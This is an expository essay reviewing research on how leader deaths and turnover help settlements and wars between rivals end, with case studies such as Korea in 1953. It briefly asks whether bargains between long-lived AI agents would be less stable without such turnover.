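# Leader deaths, turnover and fading grudges as stabilizers of settlements between rivals, and what changes with long-lived AI agents

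## The claim that settlements last partly because rulers die

In the study of conflict, a settlement is a written or tacit arrangement by which rivals share, divide or take turns with something each would prefer to hold alone, such as a province, a throne or a fishing ground. Two parties are rivals when they expect to clash repeatedly over the same stakes. The usual explanations for why a settlement lasts are the balance of power behind it, the institutions that oversee it and the losses both sides would suffer in a fight. Another explanation starts with leadership turnover. Rulers die, are ousted, retire or lose elections, and their successors inherit both the settlement and the grudge.

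If that explanation is right, it has a consequence for AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Such agents may come to bargain with one another over things they both want, and they need not grow old. The argument runs in four steps:

1. Settlements between human rivals have lasted partly because the people in charge change.
2. A change of person helps through three channels. A successor is free of the predecessor's stake in the quarrel. Promises lapse and the parties make new ones. Memory of the injury fades.
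3. AI agents with long lives, stable goals and perfect memory would lack these channels.
4. So the human record overstates how well settlements between such agents would hold.

The conclusion depends on two further assumptions. The first is that changes of ruler have helped settlements on balance, even though a new ruler can also break a peace that the old one would have kept. The second is that long-lived agents have no other advantage, such as patience, that makes up for the loss of these changes.

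### Why rivals fight when a deal would pay them both

In the textbook treatment of this puzzle, *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon imagines two parties who must split $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum, so fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Both therefore do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Such splits exist because fighting would cost the two parties $40 in total. In general, if one side would win with probability *p*, and war costs that side *a* and its opponent *b* (as fractions of the prize), both prefer peace whenever that side's share lies between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

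The result rests on three modest assumptions: there is some true probability of victory, neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and the parties can divide the prize. Fearon doubts that many prizes are truly indivisible, because rivals can pay each other off or take turns. He remarks that in the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War, presumably nobody thought of letting the two candidates alternate every few years. Custom and domestic politics, rather than the nature of the throne, prevented this.

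One reason rivals fight is private information, meaning what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. Suppose each party to the $100 dispute feels certain of winning. Each then values war at $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them $80. Talking does not solve this, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength and hiding its plans. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders felt almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese knew things about their army that the Russians did not. But the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have made winning harder.

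The other reason is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have reason to break it and cannot credibly promise not to. Suppose the $100 and the even odds are the same, but one side is growing so fast that it would certainly win a war next year, and either side can reopen the bargain then. Next year its rival would gain nothing by fighting and would have to accept whatever it was offered. War today is worth $30 to the rival. The growing side would gladly promise $40 to avoid that war, but next year it would have no reason to pay. Both sides can see this, so the rival attacks while it still has a chance of winning.

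Nobody dies in these examples. Fearon treats each state as a single actor and chooses to exclude wars in which a leader benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. The claim about turnover, by contrast, concerns individual rulers.

### What a successor changes

Suppose one of the two rulers has promised his backers $75 and expects them to depose him if he brings home less. His opponent won't accept less than $30, so he has no acceptable deal to make, even though the range of bargains that are good for both countries is the same as before. A successor who promised nothing can accept $50. Of the three channels, this freedom from the predecessor's stake is the one that researchers on leader change and war have tested most directly.

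If promises lapse when a ruler dies, the commitment problem may be easier to manage. A growing power cannot credibly promise to keep the same terms forever, but it may be able to do so for one reign. When the reign ends, both sides can adjust the terms to their current strength without either breaking a promise. In principle, these small adjustments could keep the settlement close enough to the balance of power that neither side prefers to fight.

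Fading memory can raise the net cost of war by weakening the desire for revenge, which gives a party something to gain from fighting besides the prize. If revenge is worth $20 to each side in Fearon's example, it cancels the whole cost of the war, each side values fighting at $50, and the range of possible deals shrinks to the even split. As the people who suffered the injury die and others who only heard about it take their places, the range should widen again. That holds only if the young care less about the injury, which depends on how families, schools and states hand down the grievance.

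Each of these channels can also harm a peace, most clearly when a promise lapses with the leader who made it. *Introducing Archigos*, a paper by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza presenting their data on the world's leaders from 1875 to 2004, examines 122 repeated international crises to see whether an earlier settlement made the challenger more accommodating. Where the challenging state still had the leader from the previous crisis, he refused all compromise in 41% of cases if there had been a settlement and in 72% if there had not. Where a new leader had taken over, the figures were 43% and 53%, a difference too small to be reliable in a sample of that size. The paper concludes that the moral force of a settlement does not carry over to a successor.

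The paper's own counts also give some support to the opposite view. When there was no earlier settlement, new leaders refused to budge in 10 of 19 crises, and returning leaders in 26 of 36. We would expect this difference if successors cared less about the old quarrel, but with only 19 crises under new leaders, it could easily be luck.

### Waiting for the old man to die

Magni Berton and Panel (2018) make a closely related argument about rivals inside one country in *Alternation through Death*. They argue that a dictator's old age gives his opponents a reason to wait, as an approaching election does in a democracy. His opponents would rather be rid of him now, but rebellion is dangerous and he will be gone fairly soon. Using data on 160 countries from 1960 to 2008, they find that violent rebellion becomes less likely as a dictator ages, and that a democratic leader's age makes no such difference.

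An earlier version of the work, *Elderhood and compliance* (Magni Berton and Panel, 2014), found the effect only in autocracies that had no ruling party, junta or royal family to manage the succession. In those regimes, each additional year of the ruler's age lowered the odds of civil war by about 5%, but the odds were roughly five times as high in years when the leader changed. The prospect of a ruler's death seems to calm people and the death itself to unsettle them. Counting peaceful years under old rulers misses the second effect.

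This mechanism does not fit neatly into any of the three channels because it works before the ruler is gone, but it still belongs with them. A rival who would otherwise fight holds back because he expects his position to improve as the ruler ages. He would have no such reason to wait if his opponent never aged.

The stabilizing effect of rulers' deaths might be called hidden because written rules and agreements seldom mention it. Since 1503 the cardinals have elected popes at an average age of 64, and the average pontificate has lasted about ten years. Magni Berton and Panel interpret this as a limit on time in office that the cardinals produce by choosing old men. The Venetians also elected their doge for life, and he took office at 68 on average, compared with 33 for European kings of the period. Neither office had a written term limit. Treaties likewise set out borders, payments and guarantees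 but seldom mention that the signatories will die. An exception was the arrangement at Osnabrück after 1648, under which a Catholic and a Lutheran bishop ruled in turn, with the death of one bringing in the other. A reader who wants to know why a treaty held will therefore tend to credit its clauses with stability that may have come from the signatories' deaths. Anyone who copied those clauses into an agreement between long-lived AI agents would not reproduce that effect.

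### Death is a small part of turnover

Turnover is the replacement of the person in charge by any route, including death, election, coup, retirement or term limit. Leader mortality is turnover caused by death. The three channels need turnover, and most turnover in modern times has not come from death. Of the 3,025 spells in office that Goemans and colleagues recorded, 65% ended in a regular way, such as an electoral defeat or a term limit. Another 19% ended irregularly, mostly through coups and revolts, a category that also includes assassinations. Natural death ended 6%. Half of all spells lasted two years or less. These figures start in 1875, and leader mortality must have counted for more in the centuries when kings ruled most of Europe for life.

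*Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) is an interview in which Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, described his attempt to estimate how much longer dictators would rule if they did not age. He used a database of political leaders to model how age changes the chance of losing power, then removed the effect of age. Dictators hold power for about 12 years on average, and he estimated that without ageing they would last about 4 years longer. A new dictator runs a high risk at first because he has many enemies. The risk falls as he gets rid of them, stays low for a while and then slowly rises, partly because he is getting old. Sandberg said that few dictators die of natural causes and that the threat comes from the people close to them. The economist Bryan Caplan had made a very different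 guess on the same programme, giving Stalin an 80% chance of still being in charge if his search for immortality had succeeded.

In *Against immortality?*, an online essay on whether society benefits from death, Cotton-Barratt (2022) replied that he had been worried about the rare dictator who learns how to hold a country for good, not the typical one. He doubted that the existing data would reveal it if 2% of dictators could not be removed from power for a thousand years or more.

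Some arithmetic supports him. If two dictators in a hundred ruled for a thousand years each, they alone would add 20 years to the average, more than Sandberg's entire 16. Sandberg's estimate could not include such dictators, because every ruler in the data was ageing. This does not show that they would exist, but it does mean that the 4-year figure is good evidence about ordinary dictators and very weak evidence about extreme ones.

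The limited data on long-serving rulers point the same way. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) examines how authoritarian leaders, excluding monarchs, left office between 1992 and 2019. Among those who had ruled for 20 years or more, death in office was the most common exit, at 31%. Popular revolt removed 24% and coups only 10%. Of the long-serving leaders who had concentrated power in their own hands, 40% died in office, and among those of them aged 65 or over, half did. Mortality therefore matters a great deal for entrenched rulers, though hardly at all for the median ruler, who is gone in two years anyway. A rivalry is also most likely to become personal when the same man has conducted it for decades.

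A count of deaths also misses the effects a death can have before it happens. *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (2018), a study of how a ruler's physical condition affects the loyalty of his backers, reports that leaders become more likely to be deposed as the date of their natural death approaches. Some exits that look political therefore have partly biological causes. Sandberg's model should capture some of this effect, because it measures how age affects the loss of power by any route.

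A ruler's death may change little. *When Dictators Die*, by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, argues that a dictator's death in office rarely leads to a new regime. The study covers all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. According to a summary from Frantz's university, *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), the regime survived through the following year in 87% of these cases, compared with 43% after other kinds of exit. A dictator who dies of natural causes in office has usually kept his support coalition, the group whose backing keeps a leader in power, and its members have strong reasons to agree quickly on a successor who will protect their privileges. This is a difficulty for the claim that settlements last partly because rulers die, since a successor chosen by the same coalition to protect the same interests may be free of his predecessor's promises but still have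 most of his stake in the quarrel.

Turnover among autocrats already seems to be slowing. In *The Case Against Eternal Life*, Jacob Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed near 55. He finds more support for two explanations, that medicine keeps dictators alive longer and that they have become better at avoiding removal, than for a third, that they are older when they take power. Democratic leaders have had the same medicine, but elections and term limits replace them on a schedule that has little to do with health. Nyrup also links the ageing of dictators to more international conflict. Magni Berton and Panel, by contrast, found fewer rebellions under old rulers, but the two results concern different kinds of war and both may be true.

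## Why a new ruler can end a war that the old one could not

Researchers have tested whether a new leader is free of his predecessor's quarrel mainly by studying wars already under way, where it is easiest to see who began the fighting and when it stopped. A new leader seems to make peace more likely, but most leaders who inherit a long war continue it.

### The leader who cannot afford to lose

Suppose a president started a war a year ago and is now losing it. The enemy offers peace in exchange for a border province. If he accepts, his own side will almost certainly remove him. If he fights on, he has one chance in ten of winning and keeping his job. So he fights on, even though another year of war will harm the country far more than losing the province would. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection.

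Suppose a successor takes over and nobody blames him for the war. He can sign the peace and stay in office, so he has no private reason to prefer another year of fighting. The enemy's offer, the state of the front and the odds of victory are the same as before.

Croco (2011), in *The Decider's Dilemma*, calls a leader culpable if he was in charge when the war began, or if he came to power during the war and has a political connection to a culpable predecessor. The second condition matters a lot in dictatorships, where the next ruler usually comes from the same party, junta or family. According to her slides for *Understanding Leader Behavior*, her dataset covers 85 wars, 291 warring states and 396 leaders. She finds that culpable leaders are more likely to get a favourable outcome, and that domestic audiences punish culpable leaders who lose but not other leaders who lose.

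The better outcomes fit the theory, since a leader who would be punished for losing will hold out for a win. They could also arise because leaders start wars they expect to win, while successors inherit the ones that went wrong. The difference in punishment is more direct evidence for the theory. Her later book, *Peace at What Price?* (2015), also looks at leaders who give in while they could still fight. In such cases a successor's freedom to settle can hurt his own side, because he may accept less than his predecessor would have obtained.

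If culpable leaders hold out, their wars should last longer. Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017), in *Solving the Decider's Dilemma*, studied 271 cases of a country at war between 1849 and 2003. After two years, about 25% of the wars under culpable leaders were still going, compared with 15% of the others. But once they controlled for the country's institutions, its strength and the number of countries fighting, culpability had no statistically detectable effect on whether a war ended in defeat.

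The researchers say they expected this, because a culpable leader can escape blame by sacking his foreign minister. That explanation seems weak, since foreign ministers changed in only about 5% of the monthly records and culpability should still have made a visible difference in the rest.

The main finding is that a country losing a war was more likely to concede when its foreign minister changed. This result depends heavily on the statistical method. A simple model shows no connection, and one appears only when the model allows dismissals and defeats to have common causes. If the finding holds, the person who leaves need not be the ruler, so even a ruler who never aged could find someone else to blame.

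For a leader to fear punishment, somebody must also be able to punish him. In *War outcomes and leader tenure*, Croco and Jessica Weeks add this condition to the theory, arguing that a war's outcome affects a leader's survival in office when he is both culpable and vulnerable to removal. Autocrats who are hard to remove are not punished for losing a war, whether or not they started it.

This is a problem for any argument that relies on rulers dying. Death matters most as a way of removing entrenched dictators, who have usually made themselves hard to remove by other means. They should therefore be the rulers least likely to keep fighting for fear of a bad peace. If their deaths end wars, something other than culpability must have kept those wars going.

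### Three ways for a war to get stuck

If wars start because each side misjudges the other's strength, they should stop once the fighting has corrected the mistake. Most wars do end within six months. Long wars are harder to explain, since both sides should recognize a stalemate before years have passed. Stanley (2009) argues in *Ending the Korean War* that domestic politics prolongs such wars.

In a review of her work, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev describes the three obstacles she identifies. Leaders may not want the war to end because they are gaining from it. They may fail to learn from it because their subordinates send them poor reports or because they are watching the wrong indicators. Or they may want peace but be unable to make it because an ally or a domestic opponent blocks it. A leader who fears losing his job if he signs faces this last obstacle.

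A new governing coalition can overcome any of these obstacles. It may not want the war, or may get its information from different advisers, or may owe nothing to the people who were blocking a deal. Stanley defines a governing coalition as the small group that decides foreign policy, so a ruler's departure matters only as far as it changes that group. The group can also change while the ruler stays.

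### Korea, March 1953

Talks to end the Korean War began in July 1951. The armistice of July 1953 differed little from what the two sides had first proposed, and the war caused some 294,000 more battle deaths during the talks, according to the publisher's description of Stanley's book *Paths to Peace*. For the last fifteen months, the only unresolved issue was whether prisoners had to be sent home. The Communist side wanted all its captured soldiers back, and the Americans refused to return those who did not want to go.

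Stalin was in no hurry to end the war. The historian Kathryn Weathersby, interviewed for American RadioWorks' *The Stalemate*, says that by the autumn of 1951 he had concluded that it was safely deadlocked. North Korea would survive as a buffer, and the Americans were losing men and quarrelling with their allies. The war also provided intelligence, including the wreckage of American F-86 fighters, which Soviet teams sent to Moscow for engineers to copy. Stalin urged the Chinese and North Koreans to take a hard line, telling them that the Americans needed peace more than they did. This is the first of Stanley's obstacles, a leader who benefits from the war. Culpability had little to do with it, since nobody in Moscow could punish Stalin for a poor settlement.

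Stalin died on 5 March 1953. On 19 March the Soviet Council of Ministers approved letters to Mao Zedong and Kim Il Sung, which the Wilson Center Digital Archive has published in translation as *Resolution, USSR Council of Ministers with draft letters from Soviet Government* (1953). The new leaders wrote that it would be "incorrect to continue the line" they had followed until then. Under their plan, Kim and the Chinese commander would first accept an offer from the UN commander, General Mark Clark, to exchange sick and wounded prisoners. The Chinese government would then announce that the time had come to settle the whole prisoner question, and the North Korean and Soviet governments would publicly agree. Prisoners who insisted on going home would go at once, and a neutral country would take the others while their cases were settled.

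The new leaders did not criticize Stalin in the letters, and they even advised Mao and Kim to view American aggression exactly as before. They were also insiders. Georgy Malenkov, who signed the resolution, had worked at the top of Stalin's government for years, and a successor with his connections would count as culpable under Croco's definition. But he and his colleagues now had different needs. Weathersby describes them as fearing riots at home, revolt in Eastern Europe and murder by one another, and they seem to have decided that they could not also sustain a war in Korea.

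So the case fits the general idea that a successor can end a war his predecessor preferred to continue, but not the version in which he blames the dead man and withdraws.

The Americans had changed leaders too. President Truman had publicly taken up the prisoners' right to refuse return. In Slantchev's reading of Stanley's evidence, he did so without thinking through how the Communists would respond. Domestic reasons then kept him from giving way, and he did not want to widen the war. Eisenhower took office in January 1953 and was openly ready to escalate. Stanley treats both changes of leader as necessary to end the war.

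Slantchev finds it hard to see how Stalin kept the Chinese in the war if it was so costly for them. Stalin could have threatened to stop sending military aid, but China would have needed much less of it in peacetime. Slantchev sketches a simpler story, which he considers plausible but does not claim is what happened. In it, Mao had his own domestic reasons to keep fighting, Stalin encouraged him as long as it was safe, and Eisenhower's threat to attack China itself changed both their minds. Stalin's death would then have mattered mostly to the Americans, who believed Moscow was in control and could now accept that the change was genuine.

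The Soviet letters give him a little support, because they describe the United States as ready to broaden the war, but they list this among the circumstances that had not changed. The timing favours Stanley's explanation. The Soviet line showed no such change during Eisenhower's first six weeks as president, but it changed within two weeks of Stalin's death. Son (2025) similarly concludes that military pressure had brought the Communists back to the table earlier in the war but could not settle the prisoner question, and that Stalin's death brought them back to finish the armistice. However, Clark had made his offer on 22 February, only eleven days before Stalin died, so nobody can be sure how Stalin would have answered.

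The armistice took four more months after Moscow decided to end the war. Weathersby attributes the delay to Chinese and North Korean pride over the prisoners and to South Korean stubbornness. Stalin, whose death was decisive, was the patron of one side. Mao, Kim and the South Korean president, Syngman Rhee, led the people who did most of the fighting and dying, and all three were still in power when the war stopped.

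### Successors who fight on

Korea is unusual because the change of ruler had nothing to do with the war. Most wartime changes of government are harder to interpret. Britain replaced Neville Chamberlain with Winston Churchill in May 1940 to fight differently, and other countries have replaced governments to stop fighting. When a country changes its government to stop fighting, Slantchev points out, the real cause of peace is whatever convinced people that the old policy had failed.

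This makes the strongest statistical result in favour of turnover hard to interpret. Stanley and Sawyer (2009), in *The Equifinality of War Termination*, tested the idea on wars from 1862 to 1990 and on a second set of countries at war between 1945 and 2006. They found a very strong link in both sets between a shift in the governing coalition and the end of the war. Some of that link must come from coalitions that took power because the war was already ending.

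Quiroz Flores (2012), in *A Competing Risks Model of War Termination and Leader Change*, tried to deal with this by modelling the end of the war and the leader's fall together. The effect of a change of leader then depended on the regime. It never made the end of a war more likely in systems where a leader needs the support of many people, which are mostly democracies, and never made it less likely in systems where a leader needs only a few supporters. Overall, new leaders ended wars more often in autocracies.

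He also found that the effect faded as a war went on. *Paths to Peace* would suggest that the effect should grow, since it argues that domestic obstacles harden over time and that a shift in the coalition overcomes them. Both could be right if, by the fourth or fifth year, a war has become the policy of a whole government, so that replacing the leader no longer changes much.

Leonid Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko all died in office between November 1982 and March 1985, during the Soviet war in Afghanistan. The war continued after the first two deaths. Chernenko's death brought Mikhail Gorbachev to power, and he ended the war, but the last Soviet troops did not leave until 1989. The war therefore offers examples both for and against the claim that leaders' deaths end wars.

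*Will Putin's War in Ukraine Continue Without Him?* (Cochran, 2022) examines 85 leaders involved in long and costly military interventions abroad. Most leaders kept fighting until they won or left office, whether they had started the war or inherited it. But 34% of those who inherited the war ended it short of victory, compared with 14% of those who started it.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to either group. An inherited war is one that the first leader neither won nor gave up, so it may be harder than average to end. But the successor takes over later, when the war's toll is clearer to everyone, and the first leader might also have become willing to end it if he had stayed in power that long.

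Cochran thinks successors fight on because they are in real danger. Croco has written that punishment is close to certain for a leader tied to the start of a failed war, and that the risk is most likely zero for one who inherits it. Cochran replies that people can accuse a leader of starting a foolish war, running it badly, quitting while it was still winnable, or accepting humiliating terms. Only the first accusation requires that he started the war. A successor who makes peace is very vulnerable to the last two, especially if the generals think he means to blame them. Some of the leaders Cochran studied escalated wars they privately considered pointless.

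The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Croco's results concern how audiences treated leaders who lost, while Cochran's concern how leaders acted, which depends on what they feared. A successor could be safe from punishment for losing but not know it, and the war would then continue.

### Comparing assassins who hit with assassins who missed

The ideal test would remove leaders at random. Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss?*, came close by comparing assassinations with attempts that failed. They searched newspaper archives for attacks on national leaders from 1875 to 2004 and found 298, of which 59 killed the leader. Their main analysis uses the 251 serious attempts, in which the attacker used the weapon, such as by firing a gun or exploding a bomb.

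Assassination attempts are more common in a crisis, which can itself end or worsen a war. But once someone has fired at a leader, whether the leader lives may depend on a few inches. In 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off that would probably have killed him, because bad weather had grounded his flight to Berlin and he had a train to catch. If leaders live or die by this kind of luck, any later difference between countries whose leaders were killed and those whose leaders survived is an effect of whether the leader lived.

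Jones and Olken checked whether the two groups had differed beforehand by comparing eight characteristics, including democracy, war, the leader's age and his time in office. Only population differed by more than chance would normally produce, and one such difference in eight is not alarming. They also allowed for the type of weapon, because gun attacks killed their target about 30% of the time and bombings only 7%.

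The effect of assassinations on war depended on how much fighting there already was. Intense wars were 25 percentage points less likely to continue after a successful assassination than after a failed one, though the evidence for this is weak. Moderate conflicts were 33 percentage points more likely to intensify. Assassinations had no detectable effect on whether a country at peace entered a new war.

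The estimates for existing wars rest on only those of the 251 attempts that took place during a war, so they could easily be fairly inaccurate. One possible reason for the opposite signs, which the study does not establish, is that a leader may be keeping a small conflict from growing but keeping a large war going. The results do rule out the simple claim that removing a leader reduces conflict.

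These results also may not apply to natural deaths, because an assassination leaves behind a killer, often a motive for revenge, and a successor who had no time to prepare. Jones and Olken found that killing an autocrat made a move to democracy 13 percentage points more likely than a failed attempt did, with signs of the effect at least ten years later. Leaders' natural deaths changed institutions much less. If natural deaths also affect wars less, the best-designed study of this question overstates the effect of leaders dying of old age.

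In the main sample of Quiroz Flores and colleagues, which spans a century and a half, leaders changed 73 times during a war, and only eight of those changes were natural deaths. Eight cases are too few to support a general claim about how a ruler's natural death affects a war.

### Rebels, insiders and outsiders

Leaders held responsible for a war should have more to fear from losing if it is a civil war, because they may have nowhere safe to go, whereas a president who loses a foreign war may lose the next election. In a study of civil wars from 1980 to 2010, Prorok argues that leaders whom both their followers and their opponents hold responsible for the fighting have the most to fear from performing poorly. She finds that wars are less likely to end, and concessions less likely, when such leaders are in charge.

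The leader of a rebel movement is often the person who founded it, started the war and runs it until he dies. Michael Tiernay extended the culpability argument to civil wars in 2015 and found that they were more likely to end after the government had captured or killed the rebel leader. This suggests that removing the leader helps end the war, but governments catch rebel leaders more easily when they are already winning. Whether an assassination attempt succeeds depends partly on luck, while the capture of a guerrilla commander usually follows months of military success, which might have ended the war anyway.

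The successor's background also matters. In their work on civil-war peace talks, Ryckman and Braithwaite distinguish new leaders who come from inside the old leadership from those who come from outside it. An insider is likely to share responsibility for the war and to depend on the same people as the old ruler. An outsider can repudiate the war more easily, but he may have trouble getting the army to obey an order to stop fighting. In *Leader culpability and coups during civil war*, Sudduth (2020) similarly divides people who try to overthrow wartime rulers into members of the ruling coalition with access to its decisions and people shut out of it.

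Stalin's heirs were insiders and still changed policy in two weeks, so the distinction between insiders and outsiders has exceptions. It still matters when a ruler dies of old age, because his coalition usually picks one of its own to succeed him.

### From ending a war to ending a rivalry

Two countries can stop fighting and still expect another war, even after the leaders who fought the last one have died. Kim Il Sung, the last surviving leader from the Korean War, died in 1994, and thirty years later the two Koreas still had an armistice but no peace treaty.

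Researchers disagree about what permanently ends a rivalry. A 2018 study found that rivalries were much more likely to end when a leader's support coalition changed. On that account, a new ruler with the same backers makes little difference, but one with different backers can drop a quarrel they never cared about. Saunders (2023) argues that even a new coalition is not enough, and that only a change in the country's institutions can end a rivalry for good.

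The disagreement is hard to settle because the two kinds of change overlap. When a monarchy or a military regime falls, both the institutions and the group in power change. A study of new coalitions will include most of the institutional changes as well, and a large average effect could come mainly from them. Separating the two requires cases in which different people took power under the same rules, as when an opposition party wins an ordinary election. If rivalries end unusually often after those, Saunders is wrong. Gorbachev's Soviet Union doesn't help much, since he kept the ruling party in place and rebuilt the institutions around it while winding down the Cold War.

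Both positions are hard to reconcile with the idea that mortality ends rivalries. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that a regime nearly always survives the year after a dictator dies in office, so its institutions and much of its coalition usually remain. Death would then have to work indirectly, by giving a divided elite an opportunity that it might use years later. That may happen, but a count of changes in the first year would miss it, and a count over twenty years would include many changes with other causes.

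### Iran in 2026

Iran reached a provisional agreement in June 2026, after its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was killed in February and his son succeeded him. At first the succession looked like a clear case of turnover without change, because the son kept his father's tone. By Croco's definition, a son who takes over a conflict from his father would normally inherit responsibility for it, and Khamenei's son also had reason to keep his father's supporters close.

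The succession may explain the provisional agreement, but the father might have accepted the same terms under the same pressure. The son's tough language does not rule out the succession as a cause. A leader who expects critics to accuse him of selling out has good reason to sound like his father while he negotiates, and new leaders in general have reasons to look tougher than they are. In Moscow in 1953, two weeks passed between the death and the new policy, which left little time for anything else to intervene. In Iran the gap was about four months, and it followed a violent death that may itself have changed what both sides expected from more fighting. We cannot observe what would have happened if Khamenei had survived, and one succession is not enough to separate these explanations. A provisional agreement also does not end a rivalry, because each side can sign one while still preparing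 to fight again.

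## How an expected or recent succession changes the risk of war

Rivals are at peace in most years. When a ruler dies or loses power in peacetime, the succession may make war more or less likely. An expected succession can lead a rival to wait, though under some conditions it leads him to attack first. Just after a succession, other states are unsure about the new ruler, and in a monarchy there may be a fight over the throne.

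### Waiting for a better opponent

The political scientist Robert Schub starts from the fact that peace is often expensive, whereas in Fearon's $100 example it costs nothing. *When Prospective Leader Turnover Promotes Peace* (2020) considers rivals in an armed peace, where both sides keep paying to arm themselves and watch each other. How much a state has to pay depends on who leads its rival. If that leader is aggressive, the state may have to spend so much that one war looks cheaper than decades of readiness.

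But if that leader may soon be gone, the state has a reason to put up with an expensive peace for a while. A conciliatory successor would let both sides cut their military spending. If the successor turns out to be just as aggressive, or more so, the state can still go to war, using the weapons it has bought in the meantime.

An invented example shows how little hope this takes. Suppose an armed peace costs a state 3 a year, while a war would cost 40 once and end the dispute for good. The state's discount factor, which says how much next year counts relative to this one, is 0.95. Each year there is a chance *h* that the rival gets a new leader with whom peace is free. A state that waits pays 3 this year and, unless that leader arrives, faces the same choice again next year. If *V* is the total cost of waiting, then *V* = 3 + 0.95(1 − *h*)*V*, and so

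*V* = 3 / (1 − 0.95(1 − *h*)).

If the rival's leadership never changes, as might be true of some AI agents, *h* is 0 and the loss from waiting is 60, which is more than the loss from war. If *h* is 10%, the loss from waiting is about 21, so waiting is better. The two options are equally good when *h* is about 2.6%, which means an average wait of 38 years.

That threshold is low because putting off the war for a year has a net cost of only 1. The state spends 3 on armaments but saves 2, because a war that costs 40 next year counts as only 38 today. In return, it gets a chance of avoiding the war, and with it the cost of 38, altogether. Waiting is worth it whenever that chance is better than 1 in 38. Sandberg estimates that dictators last about 12 years on average, so in a typical year one has roughly an 8% chance of losing power. Waiting would then be worth it if one successor in three were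 someone with whom peace costs nothing.

Schub tested the argument with data on military spending, leader turnover and the outbreak of war. A rival's military spending indicates the cost of peace with it, and its past turnover suggests how soon its next leader will arrive. The World's *The leftovers* (2021), an analysis of his article, reports the main result. If a rival spends heavily on its military and has changed leaders twice in the past ten years, a state is about 2 percentage points less likely to go to war with it in a given year than if the rival had not changed leaders. If the rival spends little on its military, turnover has no measurable effect.

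A change of two percentage points in the yearly risk of war is large if it lasts. For example, if the risk fell from a hypothetical 3% to 1%, the chance of at least one war in a decade would fall from 26% to 10%.

Countries that change leaders often are also more likely to be democracies, which may fight less for other reasons. But a general reluctance to fight should also reduce the risk of war when peace is cheap, so the lack of a clear effect there counts against that explanation. This evidence isn't decisive, because the risk in those cases may already be too low to fall much further.

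The measure is also poorly suited to the death of an old ruler. A dictator who has held power for thirty years has a record of no turnover, yet his rivals know he cannot last much longer. Magni Berton and Panel's finding that rebels hold off as a dictator ages is more relevant here, though it concerns civil war.

### Attacking before the successor arrives

Waiting makes sense only if the next leader is likely to be easier to deal with. Suppose instead that the current leader is a dove who would concede a lot to avoid war, and that the next in line is a hawk who would concede much less.

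The political scientist Scott Wolford has studied this situation in several mathematical models. In the model in *Incumbents, successors, and crisis bargaining* (2012), the terms a leader negotiates affect whether he stays in office, and his successor can renegotiate them. A foreign state may then have a reason to offer a dovish leader generous terms, because a good deal could help keep him in power.

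But Wolford (2018), in *Wars of Succession*, finds conditions under which the foreign state attacks the dove instead, even though it knows he wants peace. In this model, how well a country would do in a war depends on its leader, so a change of leader suddenly shifts the balance of power. The dove can agree to terms but cannot promise that the hawk will keep them. A decisive enough war, however, can fix terms that the hawk will be unable to reopen, for instance because his country no longer has the army to try.

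An invented example shows why the dove can't simply buy the attacker off. Suppose two states divide $100 a year. The foreign state gets $60 this year under the dove, but will get only $30 a year once the hawk takes over next year. If it fights now, it pays $20 once and secures an average of $60 a year for good. By the end of the second year, its total after the cost of fighting will be $100, compared with $90 if it had kept the peace, and the gap grows by $30 every year after that. Even if the dove handed over the whole $100 this year, the foreign state's total from the fourth year on would be lower than if it had attacked.

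This is a version of Fearon's commitment problem in which the ruler changes rather than the balance of power. It also weakens the argument that settlements benefit when promises lapse at a ruler's death, because the side that expects worse terms afterward has a reason to fight before the ruler dies.

Such a war can make sense for the attacker in the model, but the model does not estimate how often one happens. The attacker must be fairly sure who will succeed the current leader and believe that it can win decisively, and many states can be sure of neither. A frail, dovish leader with an acknowledged and belligerent heir would be most at risk of attack, since everyone can see roughly when the change will come.

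### Testing the new leader

Once a successor has taken office, other states have to learn how willing he is to fight rather than give way. *The Turnover Trap* (Wolford 2007) models bargaining between states when successive leaders may differ in this willingness, called resolve, and only the leader knows his own. In the model, a leader's behaviour in a dispute also affects his chances of staying in office.

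A rival who discovers that a new leader is weak can extract large concessions from him, so the rival tests him with demands and threats. A weak leader can avoid years of such demands by acting tough at the start. Because weak leaders have this reason to bluff, a tough one has to prove that he isn't bluffing. New leaders of either kind therefore take risks that a longer-serving leader of the same resolve would not need to take. This testing and bluffing can lead to a war that neither side wants.

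If other states gradually learn how tough a leader is, disputes should become less likely to escalate the longer he stays in office. Cathy Xuanxuan Wu, Amanda Licht and Wolford looked for this pattern in *Same as the Old Boss?*, using disputes between strategic rivals from 1918 to 2007. The researchers expected it only where other states are unsure about the new leader and expect to deal with him for some time.

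They found the decline only for democratic leaders who come from a different party than their predecessor and autocrats who inherit their predecessor's support coalition. Binghamton University's *Turnover test*, an article about the research that includes an interview with Licht, explains the difference. A democratic leader from the same party answers to the same voters, so rivals already have a fair idea of what to expect. An autocrat who has seized power by force is hard to predict, but he is busy with enemies at home and may not last, so learning about him is hardly worth the risk. An autocratic heir is usually secure and is freer than a democratic heir to depart from the old policy.

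One of the article's examples is Bashar al-Assad, who took over Syria from his father in 2000 with a reputation as a mild, Western-educated doctor. Another is the exchange of threats between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un in 2017. Kim had ruled for more than five years by then, so most of the uncertainty concerned Trump.

The decline appears in only two kinds of new leader. Part of it could arise without any learning, if leaders who blunder into early confrontations lose office and drop out of the data, but that should happen to new leaders of every kind.

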